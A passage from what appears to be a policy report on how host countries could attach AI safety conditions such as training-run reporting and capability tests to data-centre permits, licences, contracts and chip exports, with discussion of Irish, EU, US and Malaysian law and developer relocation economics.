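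Careful wording could get around one of the weaknesses, that the builder doesn't control the AI developer. English planners often impose "Grampian" conditions, named after a 1984 Scottish case, which stop a development from going ahead until something outside the applicant's control has happened. A condition could forbid large training runs at the site until a named agency had certified the model. The builder could then comply by not allowing the run, though the condition would still need a planning purpose.

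Foreign-investment approval is probably the existing permission best suited to carrying a safety condition. A ministry with evidence that a buyer's AI training posed a security risk could plausibly require reports on large training runs, and perhaps tests, though usually not from a developer that only rented the computers.

### The challenge to Ireland's connection policy

A case in the Irish High Court similarly concerns how far an energy regulator must pursue an aim that isn't mainly about energy supply. The environmental groups Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth are challenging the connection policy that the regulator, the CRU, adopted in December 2025. The court allowed the case to proceed in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026), and the hearing began on 17 November.

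The groups' main complaint is about fossil fuels. The policy gives a new data centre six years to reach the 80% renewable target, so fossil fuels could supply all of the imagined site's 841 GWh a year until then and 168 GWh a year afterwards. RTÉ's *Environment groups seek to overturn data centre decision* reports that the groups also say the 80% figure does not account for backup generators, which usually burn gas or diesel.

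The groups say this breaches Ireland's Climate Act and the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) also lists an EU directive on the environmental assessment of public plans and three international agreements: the Espoo Convention, its Kiev Protocol and the Aarhus Convention. These mostly set procedures, such as assessing environmental effects and consulting the public before a decision. A regulator that acts within its purpose can therefore still lose in court if it skips a required procedure.

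The Climate Act matters most for the wider question because it applies to public bodies generally. Section 15 requires them, as far as practicable, to perform their functions consistently with the state's climate plans and objectives. The Supreme Court first interpreted the section on 4 February 2026, in *Coolglass Wind Farm v An Coimisiún Pleanála*. The national planning commission had refused permission for 13 wind turbines in County Laois because the county's development plan ruled them out. The court found that the commission had not properly considered whether the climate benefit justified departing from the plan.

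Each side in the data-centre case can use the ruling. The Irish Times' *Wind farm developer Coolglass awarded 50% of legal costs* (2026) reports that the duty binds even bodies "not normally concerned with issues of climate change", which helps the groups. But the court rejected a rule that climate-friendly projects should go ahead and others should stop. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* explains that a court should ask whether a decision falls within the range of outcomes consistent, as far as practicable, with the climate objectives, which leaves a regulator considerable freedom.

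When it adopted the policy, the CRU maintained that it could require renewable power but not cap emissions. According to Philip Lee, respondents to its consultation had cited the High Court's ruling in *Coolglass*, and some had asked for a moratorium or compulsory emissions modelling.

Lynn Boylan, an Irish member of the European Parliament, opposes the CRU's data centre policy. In *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable*, she argues that the CRU doesn't need a power to cap emissions because it could refuse data centres that are inconsistent with the climate objectives. Fred Logue, a planning and environmental lawyer, takes a slightly narrower view. MacInnes (2026), in *Even when it’s not about data centres, it’s about data centres*, reports him as saying that the ruling requires refusal where something is "manifestly inconsistent" with the state's carbon budgets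 or its limits for each sector.

Law firms have mostly emphasised the ruling's limits. Byrne Wallace Shields' *Supreme Court Clarifies Duties of Public Bodies Under National Climate Policy* (2026) concludes that section 15 creates no obligations outside a body's statutory functions. The firm acted for the planning commission, so it has some interest in a narrow reading, but Addleshaw Goddard's *Coolglass clarified* (2026) also finds that the climate objectives apply within existing functions.

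In court, the CRU denied breaching climate law and argued that its primary role was to protect security of supply on the national grid, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). Reports of the hearing up to 18 November mention no ruling.

The CRU seems to be right about emissions caps, since a duty to respect an objective does not include a power to give companies orders. But it could still lose if the groups show either that the policy as a whole falls outside the range of acceptable outcomes or that the CRU adopted it without a required assessment. Judges have not treated data centres as unlawful in themselves. William Fry's *Data Centres, Climate Obligations, and Mathematical Argument Limitations* reports that, in another case, the High Court dismissed a challenge to planning permission for six data-centre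 buildings near Ennis with their own 120 MW gas plant.

This is discouraging for safety conditions on AI training, whichever side wins. Emissions follow directly from electricity use, and parliament has told every public body to take climate objectives seriously, yet the CRU still doubts that it can set conditions on emissions. No Irish statute gives it a comparable duty about AI models. If parliament passed one modelled on section 15, the CRU might have to take AI safety into account and might even be able to refuse a connection because of it, but it could still say it had no power to order a capability test. A law meant to support safety conditions should expressly give a named body the power to order such tests.

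### What EU membership changes

An Irish statute would solve the domestic problem, but Ireland also has to follow the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, not the member states, enforces these duties.

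The EU passed the Act largely to create one set of rules for its single market. According to the Act's first recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, it also aims to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. Once the EU has harmonised an area, the EU treaties let a state introduce a stricter rule only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that state. The risk that a model helps someone build a weapon would not meet the second condition, because it is not specific to Ireland.

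Ireland would have three arguments for adding its own duties anyway. First, the Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so Ireland could argue that the EU has left training to member states. This argument is weaker for the largest models, whose developers may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Second, the Act mostly applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so an Irish rule would fill a gap if a developer trained a model in Dublin and never offered it in the EU. Third, the Act leaves national security to member states. Ireland would need a real security reason to rely on this, and calling every large model a security matter would invite a challenge.

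The reporting condition has a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge under EU law if a statute limits it to training runs at Irish sites and requires little more than the developer already reports to the Commission. The capability test is much riskier, because Ireland could halt the training of a model that meets every requirement of the AI Act. A more cautious version would require the developer to show only that it has met its duties under the Act. Even that might look like an attempt to share the Commission's enforcement role. The EU courts have not settled these questions.

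Ireland might also have to send a draft law to the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting it. The EU requires this for many national rules on products and online services, and companies can ask a court to disregard a rule that a state failed to send to the Commission. These limits don't apply to Britain or Malaysia, although an AI developer there still has to follow the AI Act if it sells in the EU.

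### American states and federal pre-emption

In the United States, a county or city has only the powers that its state gives it, so most local zoning boards are in much the same position as an English planning authority. Some also face an explicit bar, as in California, where a 2025 law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It also prevents cities and counties from adding their own rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian county could therefore limit noise at the imagined site, but it almost certainly could not limit the training runs there.

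A state legislature can give its agencies whatever powers its constitution allows. The main obstacle is pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In the closest precedent, California halted new nuclear plants in 1976 until there was a way to dispose of their waste, though federal law reserved nuclear safety for the federal government. The Supreme Court upheld the halt in *Pacific Gas & Electric v State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) because the state's reason was economic. The state was concerned that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay. The court said a halt based on fear of radiation would have been pre-empted.

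If Congress reserved the safety of AI models for the federal government in the same way, a state could not refuse a data centre because of what the model might do, though it could probably still refuse one because of electricity bills. A state that wanted to influence AI training would then have to rely on reasons unrelated to its actual concern.

The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace them, except for those on data-centre infrastructure and some other subjects. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress let states keep their zoning powers over where AI infrastructure goes but bar them from regulating AI development.

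A safety condition in a building permit falls on both sides of that line because it uses a zoning power to regulate development. A court would probably look at what the condition does, not what it is called. Neither the order nor the recommendations can override a state law, because that takes an Act of Congress or a federal agency acting under one. So a state drafting a condition in late 2026 should first check what Congress has passed. If no federal statute covers the subject, the state can legislate, but it should expect the Justice Department to sue. The department could argue, for example, that the condition places too heavy a burden on trade between states. That argument is weaker against a condition on training within the state than against one on models trained elsewhere.

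### Statute, licence, contract or voluntary commitment

A government has four main ways to get around these limits. The times in the table are rough estimates and assume the government has already decided what it wants.

| Route | Legal strength | Main weakness | Time to first use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New statute that gives an existing body the power | Strongest, if the legislature has authority over the subject | EU or federal law may still override it | One to three years |
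| Separate licence for large computing sites | As strong as the statute that creates it | Needs a regulator with technical staff | Two to four years |
| Contract tied to an incentive | Good, if the incentive's own rules allow the term | The developer can turn it down | Six months to a year |
| Voluntary commitment | Little to challenge in court | Little to enforce in court | Weeks or months |

A new statute is the safest legal basis for a safety condition. DLA Piper reports that the British government intends to use new powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 as it carries out its plan to prioritise strategic sites for grid capacity. Ministers could not assume that these powers let them add an AI safety test to the criteria. The Act's purposes would limit the powers, as with any statute, and a developer that lost its place in the queue would have a strong reason to sue. A clause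 about AI models in the next bill would remove most of the doubt.

The law also has to come from a legislature with power over the subject. Malaysia's constitution gives the federal parliament power over industry, communications and electricity, so a court might strike down a safety law passed by Johor's assembly. A federal law would be much less likely to be struck down.

A separate licence also needs a statute, but it can do more than a clause in planning law. It would apply to operating a large computing site, so it could cover data centres that already have building permits and grid connections. A specialist agency would issue it and could change the tests as models improved. Nuclear licensing in Britain works a little like this, since the regulator can set "hold points" that an operator may not pass without its consent. The second sample condition is essentially a hold point for a training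 run. The drawback is delay, because the government has to hire people who understand the models before the licence is much use.

A contract is the fastest route that a government can enforce. The government could offer a tax allowance or cheap public land in return for the AI developer agreeing to report its large training runs or let an agency test its models. The contract has to stay separate from the planning decision. If a council granted permission because the developer had signed, the permission would be open to challenge on the same ground as in *Wright*. The body offering the incentive also needs the power to ask for these terms, and the incentive must comply with any subsidy rules, which are strict in the EU.

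An American state can't always avoid pre-emption by putting its rule in a contract. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v Gould* (1986), Wisconsin had refused to do business with companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law. The Supreme Court struck the policy down because it used state spending to regulate a subject that federal law already governed. A state has a better argument when a contract term protects its own investment in a particular site than when it applies the same term to every AI company it deals with.

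A voluntary commitment is the fastest option. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 without any government passing a law. Officials could ask the developer at the imagined site for a similar public promise before construction starts. If the developer broke it, officials could complain and refuse future favours, but they normally could not get a court to stop the training run.

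A government in a hurry could sign a contract with the first developer and start work on the statute at the same time. The contract should require the developer to accept any later licence on the same subject. Otherwise, the developer might argue that the government had promised not to change the terms.

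## Whether the developer would go elsewhere, and what hosts can do together

A host state could have a sound legal basis for a safety condition and still get nothing from it, because the AI developer can train its model in another country. Whether the developer would leave depends mainly on how soon another site could supply the power.

### What ties computing to a place

Most AI users don't need to be near the data centre. A signal in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back, so someone 10,000 kilometres away waits an extra tenth of a second. That hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to write its answer, but it could matter a great deal for a self-driving car or an industrial robot. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect such uses to grow and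 add that privacy laws require some inference to stay in the user's country.

A training cluster can be almost anywhere because no users are waiting for its answers, though its chips usually need to be close together because they constantly exchange results. Sending the training data there is fairly easy, at least for text. Sixty terabytes, enough for about 15 trillion word fragments, would take about 13 hours to arrive over a 10-gigabit line. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training runs as "far less location-dependent" than inference.

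A developer may still have reasons to avoid a country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention copyright laws that could make it difficult to train the most advanced models there. Researchers also told the newsletter Transformer in late 2024 that American companies would find it harder to protect their models from theft abroad.

### Splitting one training run between sites

A developer can also divide a training run between several countries. In the simplest method, each site works on its own share of the data and all the sites combine their results after every step. This needs very fast connections. Over ordinary home internet, it would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.)

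In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before the sites average their changes and continue from the result, so they communicate about a hundredth as often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that averaging can lose some quality, although DiLoCo can match ordinary training on the same computing budget.

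*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard et al., 2026) presents a version of DiLoCo in which a failure at one site doesn't stop the others. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre.

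A model with twelve billion parameters is small by current standards. At two bytes per parameter, a copy is 24 gigabytes and takes 48 seconds to send at 4 gigabits per second. A trillion-parameter model would take over an hour, so its developer would need faster lines or would have to combine results less often.

A 10-gigawatt training run could be split between a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. But Epoch AI thinks developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

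Splitting a training run across sites reduces what any one host can ask. Suppose a developer uses twelve equal sites and one host demands a capability test. The developer would have to test the whole model to comply, but would lose only a twelfth of its computing if it dropped the site. The imagined 100-megawatt site would supply 1% of a 10-gigawatt run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a site of this size "large, but no longer frontier-training scale", so on its own it would probably train smaller models or improve existing ones.

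### Where the computing is

About 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power was higher, at 78%, in the first half of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5% in 2025.

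These figures show where the chips are but not who controls them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that a government does not necessarily control an activity just because it happens on that government's territory or the company carrying it out has its headquarters there.

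The largest known AI data centre outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor. In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it fifth in the world, behind four American sites. It has 473 MW of computing load, and Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its capital cost at $17.9 billion. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips, and nothing public shows that a developer trains models there.

DayOne has another large site in Malaysia, at Kempas. Some other foreign sites in Epoch's data, republished by Globaia (2026), are much smaller, such as CoreWeave's 42 MW site in Norway and Firmus's 41 MW site in Melbourne. The list is incomplete, since the sites Epoch tracked in September held only about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

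Companies and governments have announced much larger projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW in six countries, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 5 GW in India and 4 GW in South Korea. Even so, it forecasts that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% of AI computing by the end of the decade. For the next few years, a developer that dislikes other countries' conditions can probably train in the United States if it can get the power there.

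### What a developer would pay for an earlier start

A developer should accept a condition if complying costs less than using the best alternative site. As a rough formula, it accepts if:

cost of the condition < (months of lead × value of a month) + other advantages of the host

The lead is how much sooner the host's site can start running than the rival's. The host's other advantages include cheaper power and lower taxes, and these count as negative if the rival is cheaper. If the developer has already spent money on the host's site, the cost of abandoning it is also an advantage.

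Suppose the imagined site earns $1 billion a year. Each month's lead then brings in about $83 million of revenue. This is cautious, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW AI data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. They assume that chips rent for $10 an hour and that customers use them 70% of the time.

However, lost revenue overstates what a month's delay costs the developer, because a data centre that opens late also buys its chips and pays its running costs later, and it still earns money once it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore calculate how much a delay reduces the value of the whole project. A typical American site is worth about $10 billion by this measure.

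| Lead over the rival site | Revenue at $83 million a month | Project value saved, Carnegie model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | $250 million | $178 million |
| 6 months | $500 million | $353 million |
| 12 months | $1,000 million | $543 million |
| 18 months | $1,500 million | $877 million |

In the Carnegie model, a month's lead is worth about $45 million to $59 million. A developer racing its competitors might pay more, because a better AI model could win customers from them. So $83 million may be reasonable for such a developer, but it is somewhat high for an operator that only rents out chips.

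A duty to report large training runs would cost very little by comparison, perhaps a million dollars a year in staff time. A capability test could cost much more if the developer had to stop training. At the Carnegie revenue figure, three week-long pauses would cost the developer about $138 million if the chips stood idle, and much less if it used them for inference. A three-month lead, worth $178 million, would cover the cost of idle pauses in one training run, and a six-month lead would cover two runs.

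If a rival site is ready on the same day, the lead is worth nothing. If the two sites also have the same costs, the developer would save $138 million by choosing the one without a test. In theory, the $1 million reporting duty would also make it leave, but that is 0.01% of the project's value, and small differences between the sites would probably matter more. The developer might still object to reporting to keep its plans secret, or because it feared that other governments would copy the rule.

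A host that is slower than its rivals starts at a disadvantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project typically takes 34 months from approval to first operation in Britain, compared with 24 in the United States. That ten-month delay would cost the developer around half a billion dollars, even before Britain imposed any conditions. They also find that doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site $441 million and that losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. A host would therefore need very generous subsidies to make up for a year's delay.

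A host can therefore gain the most influence by offering developers faster approval if they accept the condition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and a government could add safety testing to these criteria. But the offer gives the government no leverage if every developer can get a connection just as quickly without it.

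The formula assumes that the developer chooses one site or the other. When power is short everywhere, the developer may want both, so refusing the host's condition would mean giving up a whole data centre. An analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for AI chips would find customers "whatever the power costs". In that market, a developer might accept a condition costing far more than the table indicates. The host would also risk less by insisting on the condition, because another applicant would probably take the site.

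### Ireland, Malaysia, the Gulf and the Nordic countries

Ireland has very little to offer a developer planning a new training run, because a large site might not get a grid connection until the mid-2030s. One that doesn't need to be near Irish users would have no reason to wait. Ireland has more influence over services for European customers, and over the 2 GW of data centres that already have grid contracts.

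Malaysia is in a better position because Johor has shown it can host very large sites. For training, though, Johor competes with Texas and Finland as well as its neighbours. A reporting duty would probably not drive developers away, but a costly test might, unless Johor could supply power months sooner than its rivals.

The Gulf states offer developers speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project in the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI first, would take 22 months. That is two months less than in the United States, a lead worth roughly $90 million to $120 million for a 100 MW site. But they made this estimate before the war with Iran, during which two Amazon data centres in the Emirates were struck in March 2026 and another in Bahrain was damaged. In the Carnegie model, a long war would turn the Emirates' 3.5% advantage in project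 value over the United States into a 7.8% disadvantage. That is a loss of about $1.1 billion for a typical site, which would leave the Emirates little room to impose a costly safety condition.

The Nordic countries suit AI training well because they have cool weather and plenty of renewable power, and their distance from most users matters little for training. Finland ranks just behind the United States and the Emirates in the Carnegie model. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have all tried to attract data centres with some mix of low-tax energy, faster permits and grid investment. A developer that disliked a Norwegian condition could turn to Finland, so these four countries would gain more than most from acting together.

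### After the money is spent

A host's bargaining position can improve considerably once the data centre is built. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government offers a foreign mining company generous terms because it needs the investment. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take it away, so the government can demand higher taxes or a share of the ownership.

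Brookings has a similar worry from the American side, that host states could gain leverage over the United States because moving AI data centres would be so expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which implies roughly $3.6 billion for the imagined 120 MW site. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost. The operator could therefore remove about $2.9 billion of equipment but would have to leave behind about $0.7 billion of buildings, cooling and electrical systems.

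The equipment would lose value during the move. If the chips last four years and spend one in storage, the operator loses a quarter of their useful life, worth another $0.7 billion. Leaving a new site could therefore cost about $1.4 billion, enough to make the operator accept conditions it would have refused before construction. The loss would be smaller if the operator sold the building to another company, which it probably could if grid connections were scarce.

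This advantage doesn't last as long as it would with a mine. After four years the operator has to buy new chips anyway, and it can install them in another country. It may also need to refit the building for chips that use more power or need different cooling, which gives it another reason to consider moving. The host's position is weakest at this point, although a working grid connection is still worth a lot if a new one takes years.

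An AI developer that rents the site has much less to lose than the operator. It can leave when its lease ends, and it can copy a partly trained model to another site in hours or days. A host that imposes a new condition halfway through a lease may therefore hurt the operator most, even though only the developer can carry out the test.

Investors know that governments may change the terms, so they try to prevent this by contract. A stabilisation clause either freezes the rules that apply to a project or makes the government pay the cost of new ones. Many countries have also signed treaties that let foreign investors seek compensation through an international tribunal. India's twenty-year tax holiday for data centres that serve foreign customers is a similar promise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it unwise to fix tax terms for decades when AI could change the economy so quickly, and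 their argument applies at least as well to fixing safety rules.

A host can exclude AI safety laws from a stabilisation clause. The United Nations' *Principles for Responsible Contracts* (2011) recommend that these clauses not interfere with genuine, non-discriminatory laws on subjects such as health, safety and the environment. A contract for the imagined site could freeze the tax rate but state that later laws on testing AI models will apply. The developer would know about this risk before investing, and later developers would have less reason to think the host had broken its word.

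### Where bitcoin miners went after China's ban

China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining shows how quickly computing can move. The crackdown began in May 2021, and the government banned mining outright in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used miners' internet addresses to estimate each country's share of bitcoin's computing power.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
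| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 3.0% | 9.6% | 6.5% |

The August figures overstate how quickly miners moved. If every Chinese miner had switched off and nobody had moved, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to 31% because the total would have shrunk; it actually rose to 35.4%. By January 2022, however, the network's total computing power was above its April level, so the computing power in the United States had more than doubled. Some of that increase came from new machines, but it took only about eight months.

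The addresses are also an imperfect guide, because miners can disguise their location. Ireland's measured share was almost 5% in August 2021, though the Cambridge researchers knew of little evidence for large mines there. China's return to 21% suggests that many miners had stayed and hidden their location, so the August figure of zero was probably wrong.

Cryptocurrency miners went where they could get power, which fits the bargaining model. Kazakhstan had cheap coal-fired electricity and took in many of them at first. But it soon ran short of power, rationed their supply and cut them off in January 2022.

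Bitcoin mining only partly tests the model, because China offered miners no conditions under which they could stay. Mines are also easier to move than AI data centres. Bitcoin machines can run in a shed with fans and an ordinary internet connection, while AI chips need much denser power, better cooling and very fast links to each other. An AI operator would probably take longer than eight months to rebuild elsewhere unless it already had a site with spare power.

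### How many hosts would have to agree

Host states could stop developers from playing them off against each other by all setting the same condition. How many would have to join depends on how much power is available elsewhere. Suppose the world's hosts could supply power for S gigawatts of new AI data centres next year and developers want D gigawatts. Hosts outside the agreement can meet all the demand unless the members control more than this share of the available power:

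1 − D/S

If developers want 20 GW and hosts can supply 25 GW, members must hold more than 20% of the supply before developers need their sites. If hosts can supply 40 GW, members must hold more than half. If developers want more than the world can supply, even a small group has some influence, because developers need its sites too. Members with slow grids add little to the group's share, since the formula includes only power that developers can get that year.

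Above this threshold, some developers have to use the members' sites, but the rest can still train elsewhere. A developer might also do its inference in member countries and its training outside them. The agreement would almost certainly need the United States as a member to cover most of the largest training runs.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic about small groups. They compare computing hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and argue that hosts with even a single-digit share of the world's computing supply could do real harm if they could credibly take it offline. That may be true in a crisis, when companies cannot replace the capacity quickly. Hosts would find it harder to use the threat to obtain routine safety tests. Oil exporters can sell the oil they withhold later, but a data centre cannot recover the hours it stands idle, and the host would also be cutting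 off its own customers.

Each member would also be tempted to leave. Suppose two equally good hosts are competing for one data centre. Each values the investment at $100 million and a safety condition on the model at $20 million, and each benefits from the condition even if the other host gets the site. The table shows each host's average payoff if the developer chooses at random between equal offers.

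| | B keeps the condition | B drops the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the condition | $70 million each | A gets nothing, B gets $100 million |
| A drops the condition | A gets $100 million, B gets nothing | $50 million each |

Both hosts do better if they both keep the condition than if they both drop it. But each gains by dropping it, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to drop it is smaller when each host has more applicants than it can supply, because a host that keeps the condition can still fill its site. It is also smaller if the condition costs developers so little that they wouldn't move to avoid it. A group of hosts would therefore do well to start with reporting requirements and leave expensive tests until more countries had joined.

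### Proposals for acting together

A group can also reward its members for staying. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies, led by the United States, whose members would speed up each other's investments in AI infrastructure. Members could also recognise each other's safety tests and adopt matching rules on transparency. A developer that passed a test in Canada would not have to repeat it in Finland, so the common condition would save it money. A country that dropped the test could lose the faster treatment of its investments. But the paper mainly aims to keep AI development in democratic countries, and it doesn't propose refusing power to developers that decline to be tested.

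Some middle powers may prefer a group that the United States doesn't lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who wants such countries to work together, and a joint data-centre venture between France and the United Arab Emirates worth more than $30 billion. Joint investment would give these countries more computing power to bargain with. But it could also make them reluctant to impose conditions, since as part-owners of the data centres they would bear some of the cost.

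The European Union already has much of what a common condition needs. The AI Act sets the same duties for large models in every member state, and data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing load must report their energy and water use. The Commission could also ask them to report whether the site had hosted a training run above the Act's threshold. The EU also plans to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and could make testing a condition of that funding. No construction had begun on them by June 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

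The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing, so it has more influence as a market than as a host. A developer can avoid a European building permit by training in Texas, but it still has to comply with the AI Act to sell the model in Europe.

South-East Asia has looser arrangements. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. In October 2025 its members announced that they had largely finished negotiating a digital economy agreement that deals mainly with trade and data. Neither makes a data centre's access to power or water depend on the safety of the models trained there.

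An agreement between a few neighbours may be more realistic than one covering all of ASEAN. Singapore's pause sent some builders to Johor, but if Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all asked for the same report on large training runs, a builder could not avoid it by crossing the nearest border. It could still go to Indonesia or Texas, but it probably wouldn't move just to avoid a report that costs a million dollars a year.

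## What other states can do in response

A host state that sets a safety condition also has to deal with other governments, because the companies at the site and the chips inside it usually come from abroad. The United States matters most because it is home to most leading AI developers and cloud companies, and its export law covers nearly all the advanced chips a foreign data centre can buy. It could use this position to oppose or support a host's condition.

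### Territory and nationality

States mainly claim authority over a data centre on two grounds. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory, and sometimes conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Both can apply to one building, for example if the imagined 100-megawatt site were in Johor, with a Singaporean builder, an Australian operator, an American AI developer and American chips.

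| State | Ground | Whom it can reach | What it could order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia | Territory | Everyone at the site | Admit inspectors, or stop the computers |
| Singapore | Nationality | The builder | Limit what the company builds abroad |
| Australia | Nationality | The operator | Keep customer records, or refuse a customer |
| United States | Nationality | The AI developer | Test or report a model, wherever it trains |
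| United States | Export law | Anyone who holds the chips | Stop supplying computing to certain customers |

The last row fits neither ground neatly. The United States claims authority over a chip because American technology went into it, even if a Taiwanese factory made it and an Australian company owns it. Other governments have often disputed such claims, but companies that want more chips tend to comply.

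Ireland was the host state in a similar dispute. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes companies under American jurisdiction disclose data they control whether it is "within or outside of the United States". Storing the emails in Ireland therefore no longer protected them from an American order.

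*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that control requires more than a legal claim. It also depends on a state's power to enforce its orders and on whether the company cooperates. A host can enforce an order to halt a training run by cutting the power. Getting test results that the developer keeps in California would be much harder, especially if the American government had told the developer not to share them.

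### Who operates data centres outside the United States

To estimate how far home states' authority might extend, Richardson and colleagues collected public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found projects in 123. The projects, including planned sites, are worth $360 billion in total. Information about chips was available for few of them, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

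| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same country as the site | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fairly few of the projects, but many of the most expensive ones. Projects operated by domestic companies account for only 11% of the investment, so a country that pays for a data centre to gain independence from foreign governments may not become much more independent.

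The biggest weakness is the last row, which covers unidentified operators. If these were all local companies, domestic operators would have 47% of the investment, about the same as American ones. If they resembled the identified operators, the American share would be 75%. The data also come from news reports and government announcements, which cover Chinese projects poorly. A dollar also buys more computing in some countries than in others.

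Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this estimate, the American government has a territorial or nationality claim over about 76% of the world's computing. Epoch AI's figures suggest a higher share for AI computing. If American companies operated 56% of the 18% of AI computing outside the United States and China, adding the 72% on American soil would give about 82%. Both results depend on a sample that ended in 2024 and included some sites not yet built.

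### Chip licences as a second permission

A site with land, power and water still needs chips, and the most advanced ones can require an export licence from the supplier's government. For US chips, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports. The bureau considers the destination country, the buyer and the intended use, and can refuse the licence or attach terms that the buyer must follow after delivery.

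Export licence terms can cover much more than the sale. A January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, includes sample licence wording that requires the buyer to check its customers and prevent "unauthorized remote access". An earlier programme let foreign data centres qualify in advance, so that exporters no longer needed a separate licence for each shipment. The programme required high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

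A chip licence has two advantages over planning permission for influencing AI training. It can cover who uses the computers, which host states' permits mostly leave out. The operator also needs a new licence whenever it replaces its chips, perhaps every four years, while a host usually grants permission to build only once.

For years, US export controls had a large gap that let Chinese companies rent the best chips in a third country when they couldn't buy them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that selling computing over the internet was not an export. The United States largely closed the gap in November 2026.

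### What the United States asked of the Emirates

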